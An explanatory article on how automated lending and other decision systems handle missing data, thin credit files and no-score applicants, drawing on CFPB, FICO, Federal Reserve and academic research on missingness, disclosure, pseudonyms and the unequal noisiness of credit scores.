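# Missing data in automated decisions: when to abstain, escalate or use a neutral default instead of assuming risk

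## Missing data, thin files and how they reach a decision

Lenders, insurers and benefit agencies use automated systems to make decisions about people. Such a system compares a person's data with the data and outcomes of earlier people to estimate, for instance, the chance that a borrower will default. The data are often incomplete. Applicants leave questions blank, records go out of date, and some people have never appeared in the records at all. Some causes of missingness, the absence of a value, are related to risk, but many are not. Many systems nevertheless treat the gap itself as a bad sign, so someone a lender knows nothing about can get the same answer as someone with a history of unpaid debts.

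US consumer credit is a useful example of how missing data affects decisions, because the scoring rules and standard refusal letters are public and a federal agency has counted the people affected.

### One application, from the form to the refusal

Imagine a woman of 24 who has a job, pays her rent and has never borrowed. She applies for a credit card.

Lacking a credit history can affect an applicant before she applies. Card issuers send "prescreened" offers to people whose credit histories meet criteria the issuer has chosen. The *Consumer Credit Card Market Report* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency for consumer lending, found that in 2024 these offers led to 14 percent of applications from people with the highest credit scores, but under 5 percent of those from people with an unknown score. Issuers approved 74 percent of general-purpose card applications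 that came from prescreened offers, compared with 41 percent of all general-purpose card applications. Much of that difference reflects whom the issuers chose to invite, but an issuer that selects people by credit history has no basis for inviting someone without one.

She has no earlier lenders to list as references on the form, and her employer does not answer when the lender calls to check. The lender can write to her for the missing information or refuse the application. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has sample letters for both. One requests further information by a given date, and another has boxes to tick for reasons for denial, including "Credit application incomplete" and "Unable to verify employment".

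Next the lender requests her report and score from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' records of how people repay. The three national bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The score usually comes from a formula made by FICO, a company that says its scores are used in 90 percent of US lending decisions. FICO describes the score as a snapshot of the credit report, mostly between 300 and 850, with higher numbers for lower risk. The score is a forecast about a group, based on how many people with similar files repaid.

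The lender turns that forecast into a decision by setting a cutoff score, considering applicants above it and turning down those below. Wells Fargo told investors in July 2024 that it was opening no new card accounts under 660. In the CFPB's card report, the chart of large issuers' 2024 approval rates for general-purpose cards runs from 13 percent in the lowest score band to 84 percent in the highest, with no rate shown for people without a score.

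Our applicant is one of those people. The bureau finds no file under her name, which lenders call a "no hit". If it had found a file with too little in it, it would have sent an exclusion code instead of a score. In the code list from FICO (2025), Experian's code 9003 means that no account on the file has been open for six months, and code 3 in TransUnion's online system means insufficient credit. Both codes are numbers that arrive where the lender's software expects a score. A program that didn't recognise them would read 9003 as an impossibly good score and 3 as an impossibly bad one, and the person with the 3 would fail every cutoff. Models that need a number in every field have the same problem, but it is harder to see, because somebody has to choose the number that stands for "unknown".

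If the software does recognise that there is no score, the lender applies its own rule for such applicants, which can refuse them without estimating their risk. Many lenders decline them automatically or send them to a costly manual review, according to FICO's *Today's “No Hit” Applicant May Be Tomorrow’s Profitable Long-Term Customer*, which describes a card issuer that declined every applicant without a file.

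A lender with no such rule still has a fraud check. The CFPB's card report notes that issuers find fraud on new accounts hard to catch because they have no account history to compare with, and in 2024 new accounts made up 88.6 percent of the card identity thefts that people reported to the Federal Trade Commission. This problem applies to every new customer, but it is presumably worse when the lender cannot check the person's identity against a bureau file either.

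The CFPB's main sample form for the denial letter lists "No credit file" and "Limited credit experience" in the same checklist as "Bankruptcy" and "Foreclosure or repossession". The form also states that the credit bureau "played no part in our decision". Six months later the applicant still has no account for a bureau to record, so the next lender finds the same lack of credit history.

### Why a bureau gives no score

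FICO will not produce a score from just any file. Its minimum scoring criteria, as myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?* lists them, are:

- at least one account that has been open for six months or more;
- at least one account that a lender has reported to the bureau within the past six months;
- no sign on the report that the person has died.

A single account can meet the first two conditions, so one credit card in steady use for half a year is enough.

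FICO's *To Score or Not to Score?* (2018) makes the case for requiring a minimum amount of credit data before scoring someone. The company built an experimental score for people whose files held only debts in collection or adverse public records, and measured how well it separated those who later repaid from those who did not. Its Gini index, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.147, against 0.6 to 0.8 for people with ordinary files. FICO has a commercial interest here, since some rival scores accept newer accounts than its own does, and it sells a separate product for people who fall outside its criteria. But that interest is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

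A bureau returns no score when the scoring formula has too little data to work with, so a missing score is not a finding about the person's risk. The lender decides whether to refuse credit and can choose not to. But the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) observes that most creditors require a score, so people without one generally lack access to credit.

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders and so sets many of their terms. Under its *Eligibility Requirements for Loans with Nontraditional Credit* (2025), a lender whose borrower has no score must first check all three bureaus and confirm that the name, Social Security number and address on the request were right, in case the bureau searched for the wrong person. The lender can then document other payments, such as rent, or in some cases rely on bank-account data. The terms are tighter when a person underwrites the loan: debt payments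 may take at most 36 percent of income, and a borrower who cannot document past housing payments needs twelve months of reserves. Borrowers who have a score that is too low cannot use this route. Unlike a plain cutoff, the rule therefore treats a missing score differently from a bad one.

Cutoffs are also policy choices. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* reports that Fannie Mae removed the minimum credit score of 620 from its automated underwriting system for loan files created on or after 16 November 2025, although lenders must still request credit scores.

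### Five gaps that people lump together

"Missing data" covers several situations, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest case is an empty field, where the value exists but nobody has entered or verified it. Even then, a system can fail to distinguish an unknown value from a bad one. FICO scores come with reason codes, short statements of what held the score down, and one of them is "Time since delinquency is too recent or unknown". Someone who missed a payment last month can therefore get the same explanation as someone whose missed payment has no date on file.

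A thin file is a credit record with too few or too old entries for a reliable score, though definitions and counts vary. Goldman (2025), writing for Equifax, calls a file thin if it has four accounts or fewer, a group of about 61 million Americans. Many of them must have a score, since one account can be enough. The Federal Reserve article uses the term for the roughly 25 million people whose records have no score. FICO counts about 16.2 million files that are too old, or "stale". Of these, 7.4 million belong to people who mostly repaid well and then stopped borrowing (median age 73), and 8.8 million to people who seem to have lost access to credit after financial trouble (median age 43). Both groups have the same gap in their recent history. Another 2.5 million or so people have opened an account too recently to qualify for a score.

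Some people, like the applicant above, have no record at all. No-score applicants are those without a credit score, either because they have no record or because their file is thin. "No record" can also mean that a search failed, which is why Fannie Mae insists on checking the name and number.

A case can be complete in every field and still be unlike the cases used to train the model. It then lies outside the system's data coverage, the range of cases that the data represent well enough to support a prediction. In its 2018 paper, for example, FICO used its ordinary formula to give provisional scores to people with stale files, then compared the scores with how auto loans turned out. Repayment odds rose steeply with the score among people with up-to-date files, less steeply where the last report was 7 to 20 months old, and less steeply still where it was older. The formula produced a score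 every time, but a lender could not have told from the score alone that it was a weaker guide to repayment for people with older files.

The last gap is unobserved outcomes. To build a score, FICO compares two snapshots of the same files taken 24 months apart. The earlier one supplies the predictors and the later one shows who repaid. This works only for people who had credit to repay in between, which was true of 18.8 percent of those with nothing but collections or public records on file and 13 percent of those with stale files. FICO suspects that lenders chose the 18.8 percent carefully, after checking their income or assets, in which case a model trained on them would make the other 81.2 percent look safer than they are. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because outcomes are known only for the cases the system approved.

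Several of these gaps can affect one person at once. The woman in the example has no record, leaves blanks on the form, and resembles few of the people in the training data. If she is refused, she will also have no outcome.

Outside credit, her position is usually called a cold start, meaning that a person, account or item is new and has no history in the system. Many recommendation systems, for example, learn what a film is like from who has watched it. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) explains that when nobody has watched a film, the model's internal representation of it is undefined or poorly estimated. We therefore learn nothing about a newly added film if the system ranks it at the bottom of everyone's list. A common remedy is to use information that doesn't depend on viewers, such as the film's description, images or sound.

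Recommendation research also has a counterpart to FICO's six-month rule. *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm* (2025) looks for the number of interactions a model needs before its results are meaningful. The experimenters randomly keep a fixed number of an item's past interactions, retrain the model and measure how well it ranks that item, then repeat with other numbers. The survey *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) distinguishes new users from new items. It also distinguishes "zero-shot" from "few-shot" cases, which is roughly the difference between having no record and having a thin one.

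### How many people have no score

The standard US figures come from the CFPB, which calls adults with no credit record "credit invisible". *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) corrects the estimate of their number in December 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million.

| Share of US adults | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
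|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Record without a score: stale | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Record without a score: too little information | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

In December 2020, then, 2.7 percent of adults (7.0 million people) had no record and 9.8 percent had a record without a score.

The mistake came from how the CFPB counts people without credit records. Nobody can count them directly, so the agency estimates the number of credit records from a sample of one bureau's files and subtracts it from the number of adults in the census data. Any file missing from the sample is therefore counted as a person with no record. The agency learned after publishing its original 2015 report that the sample lacked every file that held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. A smaller error in the other direction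 came from counting files that contained only inquiries, the traces of lenders' requests, as credit records. Moving those people to "no record" raised the share of adults without a record from 11.0 to 12.0 percent, and adding the missing files then lowered it to 5.8 percent.

The best-known figure on people missing from credit data was wrong because the dataset behind it lacked some files, and the researchers assumed that people without a file in the dataset had no credit record. The correction barely changed the share of adults without a score, which fell from about 19 to about 18.5 percent. It mainly moved people from "no record" to "record without a score". This matters in practice because a lender can look into an old collection or a closed account only if there is a file.

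The CFPB corrected its estimate of credit-invisible adults on 23 June 2025, according to *CFPB issues correction of “credit invisibles” estimate* (2025), a notice from the law firm Orrick. A 2026 article in TechBullion still gives the old number, roughly 26 million, as the CFPB's estimate. That is nearly four times the figure for 2020.

### Four alternatives to reading a gap as risk

A system can abstain, giving no prediction on the case, whatever happens to it next. It can escalate the case to a human reviewer to decide. It can get the missing information from the applicant or another source before deciding. Or it can apply a neutral default, a preset treatment of the missing factor that should count neither for nor against the person.

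## When a gap in the record is evidence of risk

Lenders have three reasonable arguments for refusing people without a credit record, but each holds only under certain conditions, which often fail for someone like the 24-year-old who has never borrowed. The first is that in many populations, people without a record default more often than others. The second is that someone with a good history would normally show it, so a person who shows nothing may have something to hide. The third is that if lenders were generous to blank records, people with bad records would have a reason to get blank ones.

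### What a missing record does to an estimate

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose that 8 percent of a lender's applicants would default, and that 15 percent of these defaulters have no credit record, compared with 10 percent of the people who would repay. Out of 1,000 applicants, 80 would default, and 12 of those have no record. Of the 920 who would repay, 92 have no record. That makes 104 people without a record, and 12 of them would default:

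P(default | no record) = (0.08 × 0.15) / (0.08 × 0.15 + 0.92 × 0.10) = 0.012 / 0.104 ≈ 11.5%

A missing record is evidence of risk that a lender should not ignore, but it is weak evidence, since 92 of the 104 applicants without a record would still repay. It multiplies the odds of default by 1.5, the ratio between the 15 percent of defaulters and the 10 percent of repayers who have no record. How common missing records are makes no difference by itself. If 60 percent of defaulters and 40 percent of repayers had no record, the ratio would be the same, and an applicant without a record would still have an 11.5 percent chance of defaulting.

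In a group where nobody could have a record, the ratio is 1. For example, among people who moved to the country last month, neither future defaulters nor future repayers have a local record. The lender therefore learns nothing from a missing record, and its estimate should stay at the default rate for new arrivals.

One average can cover both situations. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 applicants are new arrivals, and that they too default at a rate of 8 percent. They then make up 4 of the 12 defaulters without a record and 46 of the 92 repayers. Of the other 54 people without a record, 8 default, or 14.8 percent. The lender's figure of 11.5 percent is correct for all 104 people but too high for the new arrivals and too low for everyone else. A lender that knew why each record was missing would estimate both groups' risk more accurately and would probably make more money.

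The lender also needs data to estimate the 15 and 10 percent figures. If it has always refused people without a record, it has no outcomes for them, which is the problem of selective labels. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out what a lender can still learn in this position. They draw a causal diagram in which the past decision is one cause of missing data, then ask which quantities can be recovered from the data that remain.

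What a lender can learn from its past loans depends on how it decided who got them. If software decided using only recorded facts about the applicants, the lender can still estimate how likely people with given characteristics are to repay, because nothing outside the data influenced who got a loan. It cannot estimate from those loans how common the characteristics are among all applicants. If loan officers also relied on something nobody wrote down, such as how an applicant explained a gap in employment, and that directly affects repayment, the lender cannot make either estimate, however many loans it studies. Even when software made the decisions, estimating repayment requires that at least some people of each kind got loans. A lender that has refused everyone without a record has no such borrowers to study, so its belief that they are risky has to come from something other than its own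 loan data.

### Three ways for data to go missing

The statistician Donald Rubin sorted the causes of missingness into three mechanisms. Their names are standard, though confusing.

Data are *missing completely at random* when the gap has nothing to do with the person, for example if a bureau loses every thousandth file in a faulty transfer. Such gaps are rare in practice, and a system can infer nothing about a person from them. The surviving files are a fair sample of the whole, so a lender can safely learn from them and apply the results to the people whose files were lost.

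Data are *missing at random* when the gaps follow a pattern that the recorded data fully explain. Suppose that staff who take loan applications by phone often skip the question about income, and that phone applicants default more often than people who apply online. Across all applications, a missing income would then look like a warning sign, but only because it is more common among phone applicants. Once the system accounts for how the person applied, it should give the gap no further weight. It can estimate the missing income from phone applicants who answered the question.

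Data are *missing not at random* when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the rest of the data. Some applicants leave the income box blank because their income is low. Others list the loans they repaid and leave out the one they didn't. In these cases the lender can learn something from the gap that isn't in the rest of the application, and so has a reason to count it. But people with very high incomes may also leave the income box blank, for privacy, so a blank doesn't always suggest a low income.

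It is harder to work out how much the gap should count. Goel and colleagues give the example of a quantity that people don't report whenever it is below 20. No amount of data from the people who do answer will show how the quantity is distributed in the whole population. A lender in this position would need outside information, such as payslips from a sample of the people who left their income blank. If it has lent to some of them, it can also count how many defaulted, without needing to know their incomes.

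Nobody can confirm from the data alone that values are missing at random, because the check would require the missing values. An analyst has to find out how the gaps arose by reading the form, asking the staff who fill it in, or calling a few applicants.

### Silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed why silence can deserve suspicion. Economists call the argument "unravelling".

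A hypothetical lender has five equally large groups of applicants, whose chances of default are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent. Each applicant has a free certificate that proves their risk and can't be forged. If no one shows a certificate, the lender has to treat everyone as average, at 6 percent. The people at 2 and 4 percent can do better by showing theirs. The average among those who stay silent then rises to 8 percent, which gives the people at 6 percent a reason to show theirs too. Now the silent average is 9 percent, so the people at 8 percent also come forward. Only the 10 percent group is left, so the lender is right to assume a 10 percent risk for anyone who doesn't show a certificate.

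The argument holds only if the applicant has the information, can easily prove it, and knows that the lender will notice if it is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender has private information and chooses whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acts. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were correct on average.

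In the experiment, silence was a sign that the sender had unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so a sender with something to hide could gain by withholding information. This gives lenders some reason to be suspicious of missing data, since people may otherwise trust silence too much. However, a lender gets feedback only on the applicants it accepts, so excessive suspicion can go uncorrected for years.

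The experiment concerns people who have something to disclose, and its result changes a good deal when some people don't. Suppose half the people in each of the five groups have no certificate and no way to get one. Those at 2, 4 and 6 percent who have certificates still show them, and those at 8 and 10 percent still hide theirs. But the silent group now also includes everyone without a certificate, so its average risk is about 6.9 percent. The unravelling stops there, because a person at 6 percent gains by coming forward and a person at 8 percent gains by staying hidden. A lender that still assumed 10 percent would overestimate the silent group's risk by nearly half. If nine people in ten had no certificate, the silent group's average would be 6.1 percent, barely different from the average for everyone.

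The 24-year-old with no credit file is in the group without certificates, and none of the premises fits her very well. She knows that she pays her rent, but she has no credit history to disclose. She could produce bank statements, but a lender whose software reads only a bureau score has no way to enter them. She may not learn that her missing history mattered until she gets the denial letter.

A missing answer can be evidence of risk when the applicant knows the lender wants it and could easily provide it. Suppose an applicant leaves the income box blank, receives a letter asking for the figure and doesn't reply, even though he has a recent payslip and could send a copy. He might still have an innocent reason, but the lender can reasonably think somewhat worse of his application.

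Lenders also partly control whether the premises hold. When a lender starts to accept rent records or bank data, as Fannie Mae does for some borrowers without scores, more people can prove that they are reliable. This helps the 24-year-old, but it also makes applicants who still provide no records look riskier, including those who don't want a lender to read their bank statements.

### Blank records that replace bad ones

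Some people have no record because they got rid of a bad one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines this problem on the internet, where creating a new identity may take only a few keystrokes. It retells the story of a woman who won sympathy in an online support group for people with eating disorders by inventing troubles. When the members found out and drove her away, she joined another group with a different story, and then another. On eBay, comments from past buyers and sellers stayed with a person who changed names, but anyone could get a new email address and register again with no record. It makes sense to be wary of newcomers in places like these, because any of them might have cheated under an earlier identity.

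Friedman and Resnick use a simple game to work out how much people lose through this wariness. In each round, people meet in random pairs, and each person either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the full history attached to a name.

When names are permanent, people can cooperate with everyone except those who have recently misbehaved, so cheating isn't worthwhile. But if players can change their names at will, one can cheat, collect the 2 points and come back next round as a newcomer with a clean history. The group could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then a single mistake, such as hitting the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody.

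Cooperation does hold up if established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a history of their own. A player who cheats and starts again under a new name then loses too much for the cheating to be worthwhile. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation than this. The loss, as a share of what full cooperation would yield, is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave and are replaced each round. If a tenth of the players change each round, the group loses about 5 percent. Honest newcomers are cheated along with the rest.

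This is a good argument for distrusting new accounts, because a seller banned from a marketplace last night could have opened a new account this morning. The argument is much weaker for people. Friedman and Resnick note that changing identity is complicated outside the internet. A US credit file is tied to a name, an address and a Social Security number, so a borrower who defaults in March can't easily apply in April with no credit history. Companies are somewhere in between, because the owners of a failed company can often register another.

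The exception is fraud, since a person can apply under a stolen or invented identity that has no file. But once a lender has verified who the applicant is, it no longer has much reason to suspect that the applicant is using a blank file to hide a bad one.

Friedman and Resnick's remedies also work by making identities harder to replace. A fee for each new name discourages people from dropping the old one, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat will keep out honest people who are poor. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for a particular community, and encryption keeps even the intermediary from knowing whose it is. Members can then trust a newcomer who uses one, because a person who misbehaves cannot get a second.

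### Account age and recent immigrants

Even a signal that predicts default well can be wrong about people whose records have gaps for unusual reasons. The Federal Reserve found an example while preparing a 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring. Its economists had TransUnion credit records for about 300,000 people from June 2003, and for most of the same people from December 2004. They added dates and countries of birth from Social Security files, which lenders and scoring companies don't normally have. Commercial scoring formulas are secret, so the economists built their own using the industry's methods. Their formula's results for each demographic group were close to those of two commercial scores.

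One factor in the model is the average age of the accounts in a person's file. It matters most for people who have more than two accounts and no serious trouble on record. For them, an average age of 110 to 152 months (the most common range among people aged 62 and over) scores 0.72 points higher than an average of 16 to 33 months (the most common range among people under 30). The points are on a logarithmic scale, and a 0.72-point increase roughly doubles the modelled odds of paying on time.

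Account age predicts repayment better among people of the same age than across the whole population, so it is not just a stand-in for the borrower's own age. When the economists adjusted the model for people's ages, the difference grew from 0.72 to about 0.97 points.

Recent immigrants of any age tend to have young accounts. The economists defined recent immigrants as people aged 30 or over who had applied for a Social Security card in the previous ten years. When they removed account age from the part of the model described above, recent immigrants' scores rose by 5.7 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to the scores of people born in the US.

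That figure shows how heavily the factor counts against recent immigrants, and some of that effect might be justified. But the Federal Reserve also compared scores with later repayment, and found that recent immigrants' scores were somewhat lower than their repayment warranted. It attributed this to their credit histories, which look like those of younger people. A 45-year-old who arrived four years ago may have repaid loans for twenty years in another country, but her US file includes none of them, so the model treats her like someone who has only just started to borrow.

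The earlier calculation had the same problem, since 11.5 percent was right for the whole group but wrong for the new arrivals in it. Removing account age from the model would not be a good solution, because it would make predictions less accurate for everyone else. The economists suggested collecting immigrants' credit histories from their home countries instead.

### When a system reads a gap as good news

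A gap can also make someone look safer than they are, but sometimes it is right to treat one as a sign of lower risk. In the Federal Reserve's model, a person who has never paid late has no value for "months since the most recent late payment". For people with one or two accounts, this blank is worth 2.54 points, while a last late payment three or more months ago is worth 1.36. The higher score is justified because lenders report late payments to the bureau, so any late payment would probably be in the file.

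The same reasoning fails when nobody checked. Imagine a hospital that uses past test results to choose patients for extra care. One in five of its older patients has kidney disease. Tests have found 90 percent of the cases among patients who see a doctor regularly, but only 10 percent among those who live far from a clinic or can't afford the visits. For simplicity, assume the tests never give a false alarm.

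Of every 1,000 patients in the first group, 200 are ill, and 180 of those have a bad result on file. The other 20 are among the 820 patients with a clean record, so 2.4 percent of patients with a clean record are ill. In the second group, 200 of every 1,000 patients are also ill, but tests have found only 20 of them. That leaves 980 patients with a clean record, of whom 18.4 percent are ill. A system that treats all clean records alike will pass over many of the people who most need the programme.

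Ranking patients by how much their care cost last year leads to the same mistake, because people who got little care cost little. The mistake is also harder to notice here. If the hospital checks the system's predictions against next year's costs, the system may look accurate, since patients who can't get to a doctor will go on costing very little.

### Who caused the gap, and could the person have closed it?

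These cases suggest asking who or what caused a gap, and whether the person could have closed it, before counting it against them.

The man who ignored the request for his income caused the gap himself and could have closed it in a few minutes. A lender may count that against him, but only as much as its experience with similar applicants supports. The 24-year-old has no credit history because she has never borrowed, and she couldn't have built one in time for this application, so the lender should judge her by what it knows about people in the same position. The immigrant repaid loans abroad, but the records never reached a US bureau. The owner of a marketplace account opened this morning may well have chosen to have no history, and the marketplace can reasonably hold back payments until there is one.

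People can only close a gap in their record if they know about it, so an unanswered letter means little if it went to an old address. Michigan's unemployment agency got into serious trouble when its MiDAS system treated unanswered questionnaires as signs of fraud. Often the organisation won't know why the information is missing, and then it matters who has the burden of proof. Some US insurance rules place it on the insurer, which must show that a missing credit record is related to risk before counting it against a customer.

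If the answers show that the gap is not evidence about the applicant, the lender still knows less about her than about other applicants, and any score it produces for her may be noisy. This gives the lender reason to be unsure about her, but not to think she will default.

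## Why uncertainty about a person is not high risk

The risk of a loan is the estimated chance that the borrower will default. Uncertainty is how far that estimate could move with more data. A lender can be sure that one borrower is risky and quite unsure about another who is probably safe.

Suppose a lender has made 10,000 loans to one kind of customer and 25 to another, and 12 percent of each group defaulted (1,200 people and 3). The estimated risk is the same for both groups, but the estimate for the second is much less certain. If the next 25 customers in each group all repay, the first estimate falls only to 11.97 percent, while the second halves to 6 percent.

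Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if more data would reduce it and *aleatoric* if it would remain however much data a lender collected. A borrower with a long, steady record may still lose her job next spring, and nothing in her credit file would reveal it. The distinction depends on what data anyone could get, since her employer may already expect the layoff.

A lender has a lot of epistemic uncertainty about an applicant without a credit record. Whether that should count against her depends partly on what the lender stands to gain and lose.

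### A lender that breaks even at 10 percent

Imagine a lender that earns 100 on a loan that is repaid and loses 900 on a default. If the chance of default is p, its expected profit is

100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p = 100 − 1,000p

The lender breaks even when the default rate p is 10 percent. No-score applicants default at 12 percent on average, so lending to all of them would lose 20 per loan. If the lender knows nothing else about them, it is right to refuse them.

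The reason to decline these applicants is their group's 12 percent default rate, not the uncertainty about each person. If the group defaulted at 8 percent, the lender would know just as little about each person but would make 20 per loan by approving everyone.

Usually the lender can find out something about the individual. Say it reads her bank statements and gets a separate figure for her alone, which economists would call a signal. The signal is noisy, so the lender should combine it with what it knows about the group:

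estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group rate

The weight w is the signal's reliability. It equals the variance of true risk within the group, divided by that variance plus the variance of the noise. For example, w is 0.9 if the noise is typically a third as large as the true differences between people, and 0.2 if the noise is twice as large as those differences.

Two no-score applicants both have a signal of 4 percent. One sent three years of statements, which deserve a weight of 0.9, and the other sent a single month, which deserves 0.2:

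- three years: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%
- one month: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 12% = 10.4%

The lender approves the first applicant, on whom it expects to make 52, and refuses the second, on whom it would expect to lose 4. The second applicant's own data look no worse than the first's, but 9.6 of the 10.4 percentage points in her estimated risk come from the group. With one month of statements, she would be approved only if her own data indicated a risk below 2 percent, whereas with three years the limit would be about 9.8 percent.

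If the weight is right, 10.4 percent of people with her weak signal will default, so the refusal is not a miscalculation. But she is in a very different position from an applicant with three years of statements, a signal of 25 percent and an estimate of 23.7 percent. More statements could easily bring her estimate below the break-even rate, but would probably not do the same for his. Labeling both applicants "high risk" hides this difference.

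Noise can also work in an applicant's favour, because it pulls estimates towards the group rate whether the signal is above or below it. In a group that defaults at 6 percent, an applicant whose signal suggests a 14 percent risk gets an estimate of 13.2 percent if the signal is reliable and 7.6 percent if it is poor. The lender approves this applicant only if the signal is poor.

### Statistical discrimination

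The weighted average comes from the economics of hiring. In 1972 Edmund Phelps published a short article, "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism", about employers who cannot observe how productive an applicant is and have to rely on a test score and on averages for the applicant's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination, because it needs no dislike of the group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the model more fully and disputed some of what Phelps drew from it. (The formula is exact when true differences and noise both follow a normal distribution. Default rates fit that only roughly, so the lender's figures above are a simplification.)

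For most of his article, Phelps assumed that tests predict performance better for Black workers than for white workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. They worked out what happens when tests are less reliable for the disadvantaged group.

If employers pay everyone their expected productivity and the two groups are equally able, high scorers from the group with the noisier test earn less than people in the other group with the same score, and low scorers earn more. The group's average pay still matches its average ability, so Aigner and Cain did not regard this as discrimination against the group.

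A cutoff changes that, because low scorers gain nothing from a generous estimate if nobody hires them. In an extreme example from Aigner and Cain, white and Black workers have identical abilities as groups, but a test measures ability perfectly for white workers and not at all for Black workers. A firm that hires only people it expects to be better than average then hires half the white applicants and no Black applicants, because every Black applicant's estimate is exactly average.

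The groups here have the same average, so any difference in their outcomes comes entirely from noise. Aigner and Cain thought this case fitted college admissions better than most jobs, and doubted that such models explain most discrimination in the labour market. Lending with a cutoff score looks much more like college admissions than most jobs do.

### How much noisier credit scores are for some groups

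Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this in the US mortgage market. They used TransUnion credit reports on 50 million anonymised people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property records, data on mortgage lenders and a marketing database of names and addresses. They inferred who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by the bureau's estimate of income. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a credit score that competes with FICO's.

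Any such study has the problem of selective labels, because a rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on. Blattner and Nelson instead looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line in the two years after applying. About nine in ten rejected applicants had some credit product to track. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that performance on other loans correlates very closely with mortgage default, but the paper's own figures show a weaker relationship. Among approved applicants who fell that far behind on other debts, 42 percent also became delinquent on the mortgage. Of all approved applicants who became delinquent on the mortgage, only 35 percent had fallen that far behind on other debts.

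The AUC measures a score's accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, or 7 percent lower. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, or 9 percent lower. R², which measures how closely default follows the score, was 18 percent lower for minority applicants and 16 percent lower for low-income applicants. The minority gap in AUC shrank to about 3 percent when race was self-reported, but that check could include only people whose mortgages were approved.

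Credit scores may be less accurate for minority applicants because the models are fitted mostly to the majority. US law bars lenders from using race in a score, so they cannot adjust the formula for groups that behave differently. Blattner and Nelson tested this explanation by building models from up to 219 credit-report variables, first for everyone together and then for each group separately. Better modelling did almost nothing to close the gap in accuracy. With their most accurate method, the AUC gap between minority and non-minority applicants was 0.047 in the joint model, 0.048 in the separate models, and 0.046 when both groups had equal influence in the training data.

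The contents of the files matter much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people with a serious past default and people who had never had a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types by file thickness, past default and loan mix. Differences in the frequency of these types explained 46 percent of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income ones.

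Thin files are therefore an important part of the explanation, but some of that half comes from files that record past defaults, where the lender has plenty of negative information and still predicts poorly.

The other half is mostly a gap in predicting the first default of people with clean files. In the May 2021 version of their paper, Blattner and Nelson attributed this partly to differences in which defaults reach the bureau. For the June version, they added payday-loan records to their models, and the gap did not narrow. They now think less stable income is the more likely cause, which would make default harder to predict from any file. If they are right, part of the extra uncertainty about these groups is aleatoric, and a fuller credit file would not remove it.

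### What equal precision would change

To estimate the cost of the noise, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender who sees a credit score and some other information, knows how reliable each is, and combines them by the same kind of weighted average. They needed to know how borrowers who barely qualify repay their loans. US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer neighbourhoods, and banks loosen their standards shortly before an exam, so the extra loans show how these borrowers repay. The more they differ from the average borrower, the more informative the lender's data must be.

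They estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. If the score were the lender's only signal, their figures would give it a weight of about 0.87 for minority applicants and 0.98 for others, both far above the 0.2 in the earlier example. But these applicants all had a score when they applied. The weight is presumably much lower for whatever information a lender can find about someone with no score.

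Blattner and Nelson then gave the disadvantaged groups' scores the same precision as everyone else's and left actual risk unchanged. In the table, a decision is mistaken if a lender who knew each applicant's true chance of default would have decided differently.

| | Minority: now | Minority: equal precision | Low income: now | Low income: equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
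| Approval gap with the comparison group | 17.1 points | 9.1 points | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Refusals that were mistaken | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Approvals that were mistaken | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

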